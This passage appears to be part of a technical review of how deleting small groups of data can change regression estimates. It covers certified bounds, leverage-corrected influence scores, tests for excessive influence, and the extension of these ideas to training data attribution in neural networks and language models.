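1. Divide the possible values of the other coefficients into regions, each small enough that most points' residuals keep the same sign and nearly the same size.
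2. Within each region, treat each point's weight times its residual as a single variable. This turns the problem into a linear program, which limits how much weight can remain once the coefficient of interest reaches zero.
3. Take the smallest required deletion over all the regions. Since the regions cover every possibility, no smaller deletion can work.

The proof that the method's answer is close to the truth assumes that only a small share of the residuals are near zero for every choice of coefficients. The version run on data gives valid lower bounds without this assumption. The number of regions grows roughly as $N$ raised to the number of coefficients, so the method is practical only for two or three coefficients. In 116 of 156 regressions of Boston house values on two covariates, the upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Some conclusions could change after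 fewer than ten tracts were deleted, while others held even when more than half were deleted.

Freund and Hopkins got tighter bounds on the same regressions with the Gurobi solver, which calculates a lower bound while it searches. The upper and lower bounds differed by less than 1 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Their methods also solved all seven microcredit trials exactly. They produced no useful lower bound on the incarceration data (48 coefficients) or the growth data (211 coefficients).

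A second method from the same paper needs no search. With one coefficient and no intercept, the removal effect is the sum of $x_i r_i$ over the deleted points, divided by the sum of $x_j^2$ over the remaining ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any $k$ numbers add up to at most $\sqrt{k}$ times the square root of the sum of their squares. Applying this to both sums gives

$$|\Delta_S| \le \frac{\sqrt{k \sum_i x_i^2 r_i^2}}{\sum_i x_i^2 - \sqrt{k \sum_i x_i^4}} ,$$

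as long as the denominator is positive. The sums run over the whole data set, so the right-hand side is the same for every group of $k$ points. If it is smaller than the slope, no $k$ deletions can reverse the sign.

Suppose 1,000 points have a slope of 1, and the covariate and errors are normal with variance 1. The three sums are then about 1,000, 1,000 and 3,000, and the bound reaches 1 at $k = 134$. Reversing the sign therefore takes at least 134 deletions. The true number is over 400, so this certificate is valid but loose. For several coefficients, Freund and Hopkins replace the sums with quantities computed from eigenvalues. On simulated data with 1,000 points and four covariates, they certified that reversing a sign requires deleting at least 10 per cent of the data. Gurobi gave no useful lower bound on the same data. Their method did not improve on the others for any real data set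 they tried.

Rubinstein and Hopkins get much closer on large regressions because they calculate the first-order part of the effect exactly. The influence scores of any $k$ points add up to at most the sum of the $k$ largest, so only the error of the additive approximation needs a bound. If the covariates are rescaled so that $X^\top X$ is the identity matrix, this error satisfies

$$\left|\Delta_S - \sum_{i \in S} s_i\right| \le \frac{1}{1 - \lambda}\, \Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} a_i x_i \Big\rVert \, \Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} r_i x_i \Big\rVert ,$$

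where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H_S$, the group's block of the hat matrix.

Each factor depends on the group, but the cross-leverages limit how large it can be for any group of $k$ points. For example, the squared length of the last vector is the sum of $r_i r_j h_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs in the group, including each point paired with itself. To bound this sum, an algorithm called ACRE takes each point $i$ in the data and adds up the $k$ largest values of $r_i r_j h_{ij}$. It then adds up the $k$ largest of these totals, and the squared length for any group is at most the result. ACRE's bounds are valid for any data. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the upper and lower bounds are nearly equal when the covariates have no heavy tails, the errors are normal, $N$ is much larger than $P$, and $k$ is well below $N/\sqrt{P}$.

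This method fails on regressions with indicator variables once $k$ reaches the size of the smallest category. Some group of $k$ points then includes that whole category, and deleting the group leaves the category's coefficient undetermined. The bound becomes infinite even if the coefficient of interest hardly moves. A second algorithm, OHARE, removes the indicators by subtracting the category means from the other variables. Deleting points shifts those means, so OHARE bounds the effect of the shifts and searches for the worst way to divide the $k$ deletions among the categories.

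The table compares certified minimums with the smallest groups that a search has found. The Boston row comes from Moitra and Rohatgi, and the others come from Rubinstein and Hopkins.

| Regression | Points | Coefficients | Certified minimum | Smallest group found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house values, three covariates | 506 | 3 | 23 | 38 |
| Cash transfers, tightest case | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
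| Cash transfers, loosest case | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon health insurance, one outcome | 21,881 | 18 | 21 | 72 |
| Autocracy and reported growth | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 |

Across the 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins tested, the smallest group found was between 1 and 3.8 times the certified minimum. For Martinez's growth data, deleting 0.7 per cent of the points cannot reverse the sign, but deleting 2.8 per cent can. Whether 1 per cent is enough remains unknown. A low certified minimum is not evidence of fragility, because it may be well below the true minimum. OHARE took at most about nine minutes per regression, but it stores several $N \times N$ matrices, which limits it to about 30,000 points on the hardware used in the tests.

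### Whether the conclusion is fragile

Broderick and colleagues use a signal-to-noise ratio to explain why a conclusion can be fragile even when the model is correct. The signal is the change that would overturn the conclusion, such as the size of the coefficient if the question is its sign. The noise is $\sqrt{N}$ times the coefficient's standard error, in the version that allows for unequal error variances. Their ratio is therefore $t/\sqrt{N}$, where $t$ is the usual t-statistic. According to the additive approximation, deleting a fraction $\alpha$ of the data can reverse the sign when

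$$\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{N}} \le T_\alpha ,$$

where $T_\alpha$ depends on how the influence scores are distributed and is never more than $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$.

For one normally distributed covariate and normal errors, $T_{0.01}$ is about 0.039. Deleting the right 1 per cent of points can therefore reverse the sign of any coefficient whose t-statistic is below about 3.9 with 10,000 points, or about 39 with a million. Some of the results Broderick and colleagues examined survived the removal of 5 or even 10 per cent of the data.

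### Whether the influence exceeds chance

The most influential group in a data set has a large effect partly because the analyst chose it for its large effect. A traditional rule flags a point if its DFBETAS exceeds $2/\sqrt{N}$. Konrad and Kuschnig point out that this cut-off suits a randomly chosen point but is too low for the largest of many. Their test instead compares the effect of removing the group with the largest effect that ordinary sampling variation would produce.

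Extreme value theory describes how such maxima behave in large samples. If the covariates and residuals have light tails, the largest effect follows a Gumbel distribution, in which very large values are exponentially rare. If either has heavy tails and the group size is fixed, the largest effect follows a Fréchet distribution, which makes very large values much more common. If the group size grows with the sample size, but more slowly, the largest effect again follows a Gumbel distribution, as long as the products of covariates and residuals have finite variance.

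The test has four steps:

1. Choose the Gumbel or Fréchet distribution from the group size and the estimated tails of the covariate and residuals.
2. Set the suspect group aside, divide the remaining data into $M$ blocks, and find the largest removal effect in each block.
3. Fit the chosen distribution to these block maxima. For a Gumbel distribution with location $a$ and scale $b$, add $b \log M$ to the location, because the maximum of the full sample tends to be larger than the maximum of one block.
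4. Calculate the probability of a maximum at least as large as the observed effect. For the Gumbel distribution, this p-value is $1 - \exp(-e^{-(\delta - a)/b})$, where $\delta$ is the observed effect.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied the test to Nunn and Puga's finding that rugged terrain benefits African economies compared with the rest of the world. Earlier work had suggested that the result depended on the Seychelles and a few other small countries. Removing the Seychelles changes the coefficient by 0.077. The fitted Gumbel distribution has a location of 0.020 and a scale of 0.004, so this effect is about 14 scale units above the location and is excessive (p < 0.001). Removing the Seychelles and Rwanda together also has an excessive effect (p = 0.001). Removing the Seychelles and Lesotho together has an effect of only 0.046, which is not excessive (p = 0.216), so a group can pass the test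 even though one of its members fails it.

Excessive influence and fragility can also occur separately. Konrad and Kuschnig examined the coefficient for one racial category in data on 20,800 law students. Deleting 77 students reversed its sign, from −0.041 to 0.112, but this change was within normal variation under their test. Deleting a different group of 17 students only moved the coefficient to −0.022, yet this change was excessive under the same test (p = 0.019). An analyst who reports only sign changes would overlook the second group.

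The test is itself approximate because it uses greedy removal to find the block maxima, and missing the most influential group in a block can distort the fitted distribution. The theory also assumes that covariates and residuals are independent, which is false when the spread of the errors depends on the covariates. An analyst who tests several coefficients or group sizes needs to correct for multiple testing.

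### How large a group to consider

Huang and colleagues follow Broderick and colleagues in using 1 per cent of the data as a default limit. Delabie and Goplerud (2025), in *Assessing Robustness of Post-Estimation Quantities of Interest*, advise political scientists to examine groups of no more than about 2 per cent and not to rely on influence scores beyond about 2.5 per cent. If the scores suggest that changing the result requires removing a larger group, they would report only that they found no evidence of fragility. This is sensible, because the estimate of 19 per cent in the incarceration study was more than three times too high.

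Delabie and Goplerud base the limit on the analysis by Broderick and colleagues, which shows that the approximation works well when the deleted fraction is small. A calculation for a large sample with one normal covariate, normal errors and no intercept gives a similar answer. The most influential points in such a sample have above-average leverage, so the additive estimate falls short by more than the fraction deleted.

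| Share of data deleted | Shortfall in the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 7% |
| 2.5% | 9% |
| 10% | 23% |

Removing no more than 2 to 2.5 per cent of the points thus keeps the error below a tenth in data like these. This limit does not ensure accuracy when the removed points are outliers with high leverage, such as the distant subgroup, which made up only 1 per cent of the data. The total leverage of the removed points predicts accuracy better than their number does.

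### What to do with an influential group

Konrad and Kuschnig describe influential groups as "diagnostic rather than prescriptive", since they can come from contamination, a misspecified model, a distinct subgroup or a real effect. In the full set of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrow records, one looks like an error because its values for head length and tarsus (a leg bone) length would look normal if swapped. Deleting it changes the coefficient relating the two lengths from 0.011 to 0.219. The Boston tracts with large-lot zoning, by contrast, are a real subgroup, mostly suburbs.

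The model may also be wrong. Delabie and Goplerud simulated 1,000 points from a curve and fitted a straight line. Deleting the most influential 1 per cent changed the line considerably, and the deleted points all had extreme covariate values. When they fitted a curve instead, deleting its most influential 1 per cent made almost no difference. Dropping the points from the straight-line fit would have hidden the fact that a straight line was the wrong model.

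They advise against excluding an influential group from the reported results. The search picks points for their effect on the estimate, so refitting without them gives a worst case, not a corrected estimate. They suggest first looking for what the points have in common, for example with a small decision tree, and then allowing for curved relationships and effects that differ between subgroups. They tried this on a study of how often Swiss legislators voted against their constituents' wishes. Deleting 21 of the 20,260 observations made the coefficient on ties to sectional interest groups, such as farmers' associations, statistically insignificant. When they applied the tree to a larger influential group, 1 per cent of the data, just over half the points came from legislators with at least 14 such ties who had voted against their constituents more often than the model predicted. These observations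 made up only 0.5 per cent of the data.

If an error explains the group, the analyst can correct or exclude the records and say so. If the analyst finds no cause after reasonable checks, Delabie and Goplerud recommend reporting the results with and without the group, along with the steps taken to explain the difference.

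## What carries over to training data attribution

Influence scores for classifiers and neural networks use the same first-order approximation as those for regressions and have the same weaknesses. The corrections carry over less completely, because dividing by one minus the leverage gives the exact effect of removing a point only in least squares, and retraining most neural networks does not give a unique result to compare an estimate with.

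### Replacing the exact refit with a Newton step

Suppose training chooses parameters $\theta$ that minimise the sum of a loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ over $N$ examples. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of example $i$'s loss and $A_i$ the matrix of its second derivatives. The sum of these matrices is the Hessian $A$ of the total loss, which describes how the loss curves around its minimum and takes the place of $X^\top X$. In least squares, with half the squared error as the loss, $g_i = -x_i r_i$ and $A = X^\top X$.

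Newton's method replaces a function with the quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at the current point, then jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. One such step on the remaining data, starting from $\hat\theta$, estimates a group's removal effect on the parameters as

$$\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S} \approx -A_{-S}^{-1} \sum_{i \in S} g_i ,$$

where $A_{-S}$ is the sum of $A_i$ over the remaining examples. The influence estimate is the same expression with $A$ in place of $A_{-S}$. Multiplying either one by the gradient of the quantity of interest gives an estimate for that quantity.

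Squared-error loss is quadratic, so in least squares the Newton step gives exactly the refitted parameters. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability $p_i$ that example $i$ belongs to one of two classes, example $i$ contributes $A_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$ to the curvature. Refitting changes the probabilities and therefore the curvature, but the Newton step uses the curvature at the old parameters.

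A small example shows the difference. Ten people answer a question and two say yes. A logistic regression with only an intercept estimates the log-odds of a yes as $\log(2/8) = -1.39$. Removing one yes answer changes the log-odds to $\log(1/8) = -2.08$, so the exact removal effect is a drop of 0.69.

| Estimate of the removal effect | One yes deleted | Both yeses deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 0.50 | 1.00 |
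| Sum of single-example Newton steps | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| One Newton step for the group | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Exact refit | 0.69 | Infinite |

For one deletion, a second Newton step with recomputed curvature brings the estimate to 0.69. Deleting both yeses leaves only noes, so the log-odds have no finite best value. The leverages of the two yeses sum to only 0.2, so a check on total leverage would not have detected this problem.

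In their paper on Newton steps, Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that one step comes close to the refit if the loss on the remaining data has strong enough curvature near the step and that curvature changes little along the way. Earlier proofs required strong curvature at every parameter value, which is often unrealistic. For logistic regression with $P$ normally distributed features, they also work out how the errors grow with the number of deleted examples $k$. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the results assume that $k$ and $P$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$.

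| Group of $k$ examples | Error of the Newton step | Gap between Newton step and influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $kP/N^2$ | $\sqrt{kP}\,(k + P)/N^2$ |
| Worst possible | $(k^2 + kP)/N^2$ | $(k^2 + \sqrt{k}\,P^{3/2})/N^2$ |

If $P$ is much larger than $k$, the Newton step is far more accurate than the influence estimate in both rows. If $k$ is larger than $P$, both entries for the worst group are of order $k^2/N^2$, so the theory no longer shows that the Newton step is more accurate there. The worst groups are the ones that interest an analyst looking for the most influential set.

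### Rescaled influence functions

A Newton step needs a new inverse for every group. Rescaled influence functions avoid this by taking one Newton step for each example alone and adding up the results, which makes them the general form of the leverage-corrected additive approximation. In logistic regression, Rubinstein and Hopkins obtain each term by dividing the influence score by $1 - h_i$, with the generalised leverage

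$$h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i .$$

In logistic regression, leverage depends on the fitted model as well as on the features. An example that the model classifies with near certainty has a small $p_i(1 - p_i)$, so its leverage is usually small even if its features are extreme.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates with actual refits on five classification tasks. Two, Dogfish and Enron, come from the earlier group experiments of Koh and colleagues. Two more involve distinguishing cats from dogs and trucks from cars, with 9,600 images and 2,048 features each. The fifth involves distinguishing natural from artificial sounds, with 1,600 recordings and 512 features. The features in these last three tasks came from a pretrained neural network. The removed groups contained 0.1 to 5 per cent of the training data and were either random or made up of similar examples. For each group,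 Rubinstein and Hopkins measured the change in test predictions, in test loss and in the loss on the training set, including the removed examples.

The rescaled estimates were close to the true effects in almost every case and agreed with the full Newton step, while the plain influence estimates were usually too small. The exception was the sound recordings, where the rescaled estimates had visible errors. Rubinstein and Hopkins also added one mislabelled image to the truck and car data and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The rescaled estimates were again much closer to the true change than the plain ones.

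Two further experiments varied the leverages. The first took smaller and smaller samples from 40,000 film reviews with 512 features. The two estimates agreed when the sample was large, but the plain one became less accurate as the sample shrank. The second varied the penalty on large coefficients in the Dogfish data. The two estimates agreed when the penalty was strong, because it adds curvature that deleting points doesn't remove.

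Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that similar leverages explain why Koh and colleagues found strong correlations despite the shortfall. On the cat and dog images, however, the relationship between estimated and actual effects differed with how the groups were chosen. The plain estimates misranked the groups, while the rescaled estimates remained accurate.

The theorem behind rescaled influence functions excludes clusters, such as the two copies of (10, 10) in the six-point regression, by requiring that different examples barely interact. For every pair of examples, two measures of interaction must stay below small constants $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. In least squares these conditions reduce to

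$$|h_{ij}| \le \delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |h_{ij}\, r_j| \le \varepsilon ,$$

so they are limits on the cross-leverages. Let $h$ be the largest leverage, $\eta$ the largest absolute multiplier $|a_i|$ and $C$ the largest value of $\sqrt{h_i}\,|r_i|$. For groups of up to $(1 - h)/(2\delta)$ points, the gap between the leverage-corrected sum and the exact effect is then at most

$$k^2\, \eta \left(1 + \frac{2}{1 - h}\right)\left(\varepsilon + \frac{C\,\delta}{1 - h}\right).$$

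With two copies of (10, 10), the leverage and the cross-leverage are both 0.476, so the size limit is 0.55 and the theorem does not cover the pair. In models other than linear regression, the bound applies only to the approximation's distance from the Newton step, which has its own error.

For least squares with normally distributed covariates, a typical cross-leverage is about $\sqrt{P}/N$. Rubinstein and Hopkins conclude that their theorem covers groups of up to roughly $N/\sqrt{P}$ points. The earlier guarantee by Giordano and colleagues for plain influence functions covers up to roughly $N/P^2$. With $N = 10{,}000$ points and $P = 25$ covariates, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2,000 points instead of 16. Near-duplicates with high leverage violate the condition no matter how large the data set is.

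### When parameters are as numerous as examples

Classical theory assumes that the number of parameters $P$ stays fixed as the number of examples $N$ grows, so the average leverage $P/N$ goes to zero. If $P$ grows in proportion to $N$, the average leverage stays constant. Once there are as many independent parameters as examples, a least-squares fit passes through every point and every leverage equals 1.

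A penalty on large coefficients lowers the leverages, and their sum is then the effective number of parameters. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples. With a weak penalty, the leverages added up to 0.344 times the number of parameters, an average of 0.69 per example. At that leverage, an influence score misses more than two thirds of the effect of removing an example. With a strong penalty, the average leverage was below 0.05.

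Zou and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed features and a smooth penalised loss, the influence score equals $1 - h_i$ times the true effect, apart from a smaller error. Their replacement, Newfluence, divides the estimated change in the parameters by $1 - h_i$. It then computes the test loss at the shifted parameters instead of assuming that the loss changes linearly.

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of examples and −1 if they disagree on every pair. With the weak penalty, tau between the estimated and true rankings was 0.88 for influence functions and about 1.00 for Newfluence. With the strong penalty, both methods matched the true ranking. A tau of 0.88 means that 94 per cent of pairs were in the right order. Influence functions therefore ranked the examples fairly well, even though they missed most of a typical effect.

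*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) helps to explain this. An example's influence approaches a function of that example alone when examples far outnumber parameters, but it also depends on all the other training examples when the two numbers are comparable. Cui still derives how the influences are distributed over the training set, measuring each by the squared distance that the parameters move after removing that example.

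For squared-error loss, these squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, scaled by the model's test error, so each behaves like the square of a single normal variable. The scale factor shows that this variable is the deleted residual, the example's distance from the fit made without it. A removal effect also depends on leverage, but leverage varies so little between examples that it is effectively constant and doesn't change the ranking.

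In such a distribution, about one example in a hundred has a squared influence above 6.6 times the average, and there are no distant outliers. In a simulated classification task with 8,000 examples and 4,000 parameters, Cui also found many examples with low to moderate influence, and the number of examples fell rapidly as influence increased. The more influential examples were, on average, closer to the boundary between the classes. Normally distributed features give every example similar leverage, so neither analysis covers the case where one example's leverage is very different from the rest.

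### Whether preserved rankings are enough

TRAK, an attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes influence estimates feasible for large networks. It first approximates the network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. It then compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and applies the leverage-corrected formula for a single deletion. In practice, Park and colleagues dropped the leverage correction because omitting it hardly affected performance.

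In *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings*, Tong, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that the straight-line step can produce errors as large as the influence itself, while the error from the leave-one-out formula is negligible. The projection can also add a large error if it compresses the gradients too far. Even so, an example closely related to a prediction has a much larger true influence on it than an unrelated example, and the estimates preserve this separation unless the projection is too small.

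They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, by shrinking the images and fitting a logistic regression with 1,728 parameters. For 100 training images and 100 test images, they computed the true effect of deleting each training image on its own. Before projection, the estimates had a correlation of 0.916 with the true effects. The estimates ranked the most influential training image first for 68 of the 100 test images and the top three in the right order for 15. The estimated lists of the top 3 to top 50 images overlapped with the true lists by 70 to 78 per cent.

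An overlap of this size is enough for finding training images that bear on a prediction. It is less reliable for finding the single most influential image, which the estimates missed in about a third of cases. Under the theorem, the estimates separate related examples from unrelated ones but may not rank the related ones correctly.

Hu and colleagues warn that influence estimates can correlate strongly with true effects and still mislead for extreme examples. In the five-point regression with an outlier at (10, 10), the scores have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the true effects, and the only error is that (1, 30) ranks above the outlier. A mostly correct ranking is useful for retrieving relevant examples, but an analyst checking whether a conclusion depends on one record needs the top of the list to be right. Even if the top is right, masking can hide the most influential group.

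### When the quantity of interest is curved

The earlier sections mostly tracked a coefficient, which is linear in the parameters, so additivity could fail only because the parameters respond nonlinearly to deletion. In machine learning, the quantity of interest is often a loss on held-out data, which is nonlinear in the parameters and so adds a second source of non-additivity. Even if every deletion moved the parameters by a fixed amount, the change in loss from deleting several points together would not equal the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone.

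Write $\Delta\theta = \hat\theta - \hat\theta_{-S}$ for the removal effect on the parameters, and let $F$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the quantity of interest $f$ at $\hat\theta$. To second order, the removal effect on $f$ is

$$f(\hat\theta) - f(\hat\theta_{-S}) \approx \nabla f^\top \Delta\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^\top F\, \Delta\theta .$$

The influence approximation simplifies this by estimating $\Delta\theta$ to first order and dropping the second term. In the six-point regression, deleting both copies of (10, 10) lowers the slope from 0.905 to −1. If the quantity of interest is the squared error at a held-out point (1, 1), it rises from 0.009 to 4, so the removal effect is 0.009 − 4 ≈ −3.99.

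| Change in the slope | Error treated as a straight line | Curvature of the error included |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate, 0.091 | −0.017 | −0.026 |
| Exact, 1.905 | −0.363 | −3.991 |

Each correction alone accounts for less than 10 per cent of the effect. The curvature matters so much because the fitted line passes close to the held-out point, where the squared error is nearly flat.

When the gradient of the measured quantity is exactly zero, every influence score is zero too. Hu and colleagues give two examples, the total training loss and the squared distance from the original parameters. Both are minimized at $\hat\theta$, so first-order scores cannot rank training examples by their effect on either.

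*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds the curvature of the quantity of interest but keeps the first-order estimate of the parameters, as in the top right of the table. If $u_i$ is the first-order parameter shift from example $i$, the new term is a sum of $u_i^\top F u_j$ over all pairs in the group. A pair has a positive value when its two shifts change the quantity of interest in similar ways. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that a pair of similar examples has a positive value if their labels match and a negative value if they differ.

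Basu and colleagues' second-order method refines the parameter shift instead. Heo and colleagues argue that this is less stable in neural networks, where the best parameters may not change smoothly with the data weights.

They tested the methods on six combinations of data set and model, including two regression data sets. The models ranged from logistic regression to a small image network. They removed groups of similar examples to make the task hard for additive methods, retrained without each group, and measured the change in average held-out loss. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation with the true effects in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the plain influence estimate. Adding the term from Basu and colleagues either made little difference or substantially reduced the correlation. Rank correlation does not measure whether the estimated sizes were right,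 and the table above suggests that they can be far off for high-leverage groups.

Heo and colleagues also used the method to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 examples of instructions and answers, they selected 13,534 for each of seven benchmarks, adding one example at a time and penalising candidates whose effect resembled that of examples already chosen. The fine-tuned models averaged 66.9 across the benchmarks, compared with 63.0 when examples were selected at random and 57.3 when they were selected for the highest influence scores. The last comparison isolates the effect of the interaction term, because the two procedures were otherwise the same.

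The gap was widest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Selection by influence score reached 19 per cent there, compared with 47 per cent for random selection and 53 per cent for the interaction-aware method. Two methods that picked text resembling the benchmark reached about 58 per cent, though they averaged below random selection overall.

### Redundant when added, amplifying when removed

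Heo and colleagues write that summing scores overstates the effect of near-duplicates, because a second copy adds little to the first. Hu and colleagues prove that summing individual effects understates the effect of removing duplicates. The two claims are compatible because the first is about adding copies and the second is about removing them.

The four ordinary points in the running example give a slope of −1. Adding one copy of (10, 10) raises the slope by 1.818, and adding a second raises it by only 0.087. Deleting the copies reverses these steps, so the first deletion lowers the slope by 0.087 and the second by 1.818. Estimating the effect of both copies by doubling the first step therefore gives 3.64 for addition but only 0.17 for removal, while the true total is 1.905 either way. The effect of successive deletions grows like this whenever each added copy has a smaller effect than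 the one before.

A method that works for adding data can therefore fail for removing it, and vice versa. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, measure both effects by the uncertainty of a prediction. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty from training on a group alone, and information loss is the increase from leaving that group out of the full training set. They report that information gain has diminishing returns and information loss does not, so the classical 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection covers only information gain.

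The difference showed up when they selected 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on those alone. Greedy selection by information gain led to 35.3 per cent accuracy on test images, compared with 30.8 per cent for random selection. Two additive attribution methods did worse than random, with 23.2 per cent for an influence-function method and 15.7 per cent for TRAK. Much of their shortfall came from choosing too many images of some classes. Balancing the classes raised their accuracy considerably, but not to the level of information gain. Information loss also worked poorly for choosing which images to keep, although it worked well for finding images whose removal changes a prediction.

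The interaction term of Heo and colleagues can adjust the predicted effect of removal in the wrong direction. They reason that removing several redundant, harmful examples brings diminishing benefits, so their term reduces the predicted benefit. But the parameters may respond more strongly with each deletion. In the six-point regression, if the held-out point is (1, −1), both copies of (10, 10) are harmful. Deleting them lowers the squared error by 3.63, but the influence scores predict a reduction of 0.346, and the interaction term lowers that prediction to 0.337. The parameters' increasing response outweighs the diminishing benefit that the term describes.

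Greedy removal, which recomputes the influence scores after each deletion to account for how the parameters change, also has an advantage outside linear regression. Hu and colleagues compared it with removal based on a single ranking by influence scores, using a logistic regression on waveform data and a small neural network on handwritten digits. They measured the effect on the log-odds that the model assigned to the correct class of a test example. In both cases, greedy removal had the larger average effect at every group size, and it had the larger effect on more of the individual test examples.

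Training a neural network twice on the same data can give different results, so for the digits they averaged over five networks. Greedy removal then requires retraining all five after each deletion, so they had to approximate parts of the procedure to make it computationally feasible.

### How researchers score attribution methods

Researchers often compare attribution methods by the Linear Datamodeling Score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the calculation:

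1. Draw many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output for a chosen test example.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs, and average it over many test examples.

Hu and colleagues object to the third step, which assumes that the effects of individual examples are additive. A high score could mean that a method attributes well, or only that it fits this assumption. They call for measures that reflect how an example's effect depends on the rest of the data.

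The algebra of least squares supports the objection and shows where the score is informative. The score is a poor test of whether a method gets the size of effects right, because a rank correlation ignores the shortfall common to summed influence scores for large random groups. It is also a poor test for clusters, because random subsets rarely leave out a whole cluster. In the distant-subgroup simulation, which has ten outliers among 1,010 points, a random half of the data excludes all ten less than once in a thousand draws. An additive method could do well on the other draws and still miss the effect of the one group that reverses the slope.

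*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example where the score is undefined. Four groups of training data form two pairs, and a model succeeds only if its training data include at least one group from each pair. The Shapley value, which averages a group's contribution over every order of adding the groups, is 1/4 for each group. Adding these values predicts 1/2 for any two groups, but four of the six choices of two groups succeed and two fail. Because the predictions are all equal, their rank correlation with the outcomes is undefined, even though each Shapley value is exact.

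The same paper comes closest to a reply to Hu and colleagues. It treats the score as a valid measure only of how useful additive scores are for prediction, and recommends testing non-additive predictions directly. In an experiment with twelve groups, a non-additive model's predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.164, while sums of its individual scores correlated at 0.031. Both correlations are low, and the experiment used only two independent training seeds.

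Other researchers have kept using the score while acknowledging what it assumes. *RL-IF* (2026), which traces the behaviour of reinforcement learning systems to their training data, reports the score but notes that it "implicitly assumes approximate linear additivity". *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times on each subset to average out randomness, but still predicts by summing over individual examples. Heo and colleagues avoid assuming additivity by computing a rank correlation between retraining results and a method's predictions for whole groups, which need not be additive. They also use groups of similar examples, which tests interactions that random subsets mostly miss.

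### Models without a unique optimum

Every comparison with an exact refit relies on there being one best set of parameters and on training finding it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, because their loss can have many minima and curve downwards in some directions, and training typically stops before reaching any minimum. To make the Hessian invertible, researchers add a positive constant to its diagonal, which changes the quantity being estimated.

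In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues found that influence functions for neural networks approximate retraining without an example poorly, but approximate the solution of a different problem well. That problem is to find parameters near those of the trained network that raise the loss on the chosen example while keeping the outputs on the training data close to what they were.

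Least squares cannot distinguish the two problems. Without the penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, the second problem minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(x_j^\top \theta - x_j^\top \hat\theta\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(y_i - x_i^\top \theta\right)^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(A - x_i x_i^\top)(\hat\theta - \theta) = x_i r_i$, which is the equation for the exact effect of deleting point $i$. Retraining and the second problem therefore have the same answer in a regression, but their answers can differ in a neural network. An influence score that is inaccurate for retraining may still be accurate for the second problem.

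Later work on the mismatch considers the randomness of training. The same data can produce different networks, depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how removing data changes the distribution of outputs over training runs. Some examples change this distribution considerably without necessarily changing its mean. The paper also derives influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the training process, without assuming that the loss is convex. This gives influence scores a meaning in neural networks, but it does not make removal effects additive.

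In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high influence scores identify relevant training data for language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or word fragments), then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the pattern or fact, the sentences must have taught it, and influence functions should rank them highly.

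On average the highest-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The results also varied with the task, the size of the model and the approximation to the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length to keep a few very large ones from dominating. The score then measures similarity rather than how much a removal would change the model, so a method could pass their test and still misjudge the size of every removal effect.
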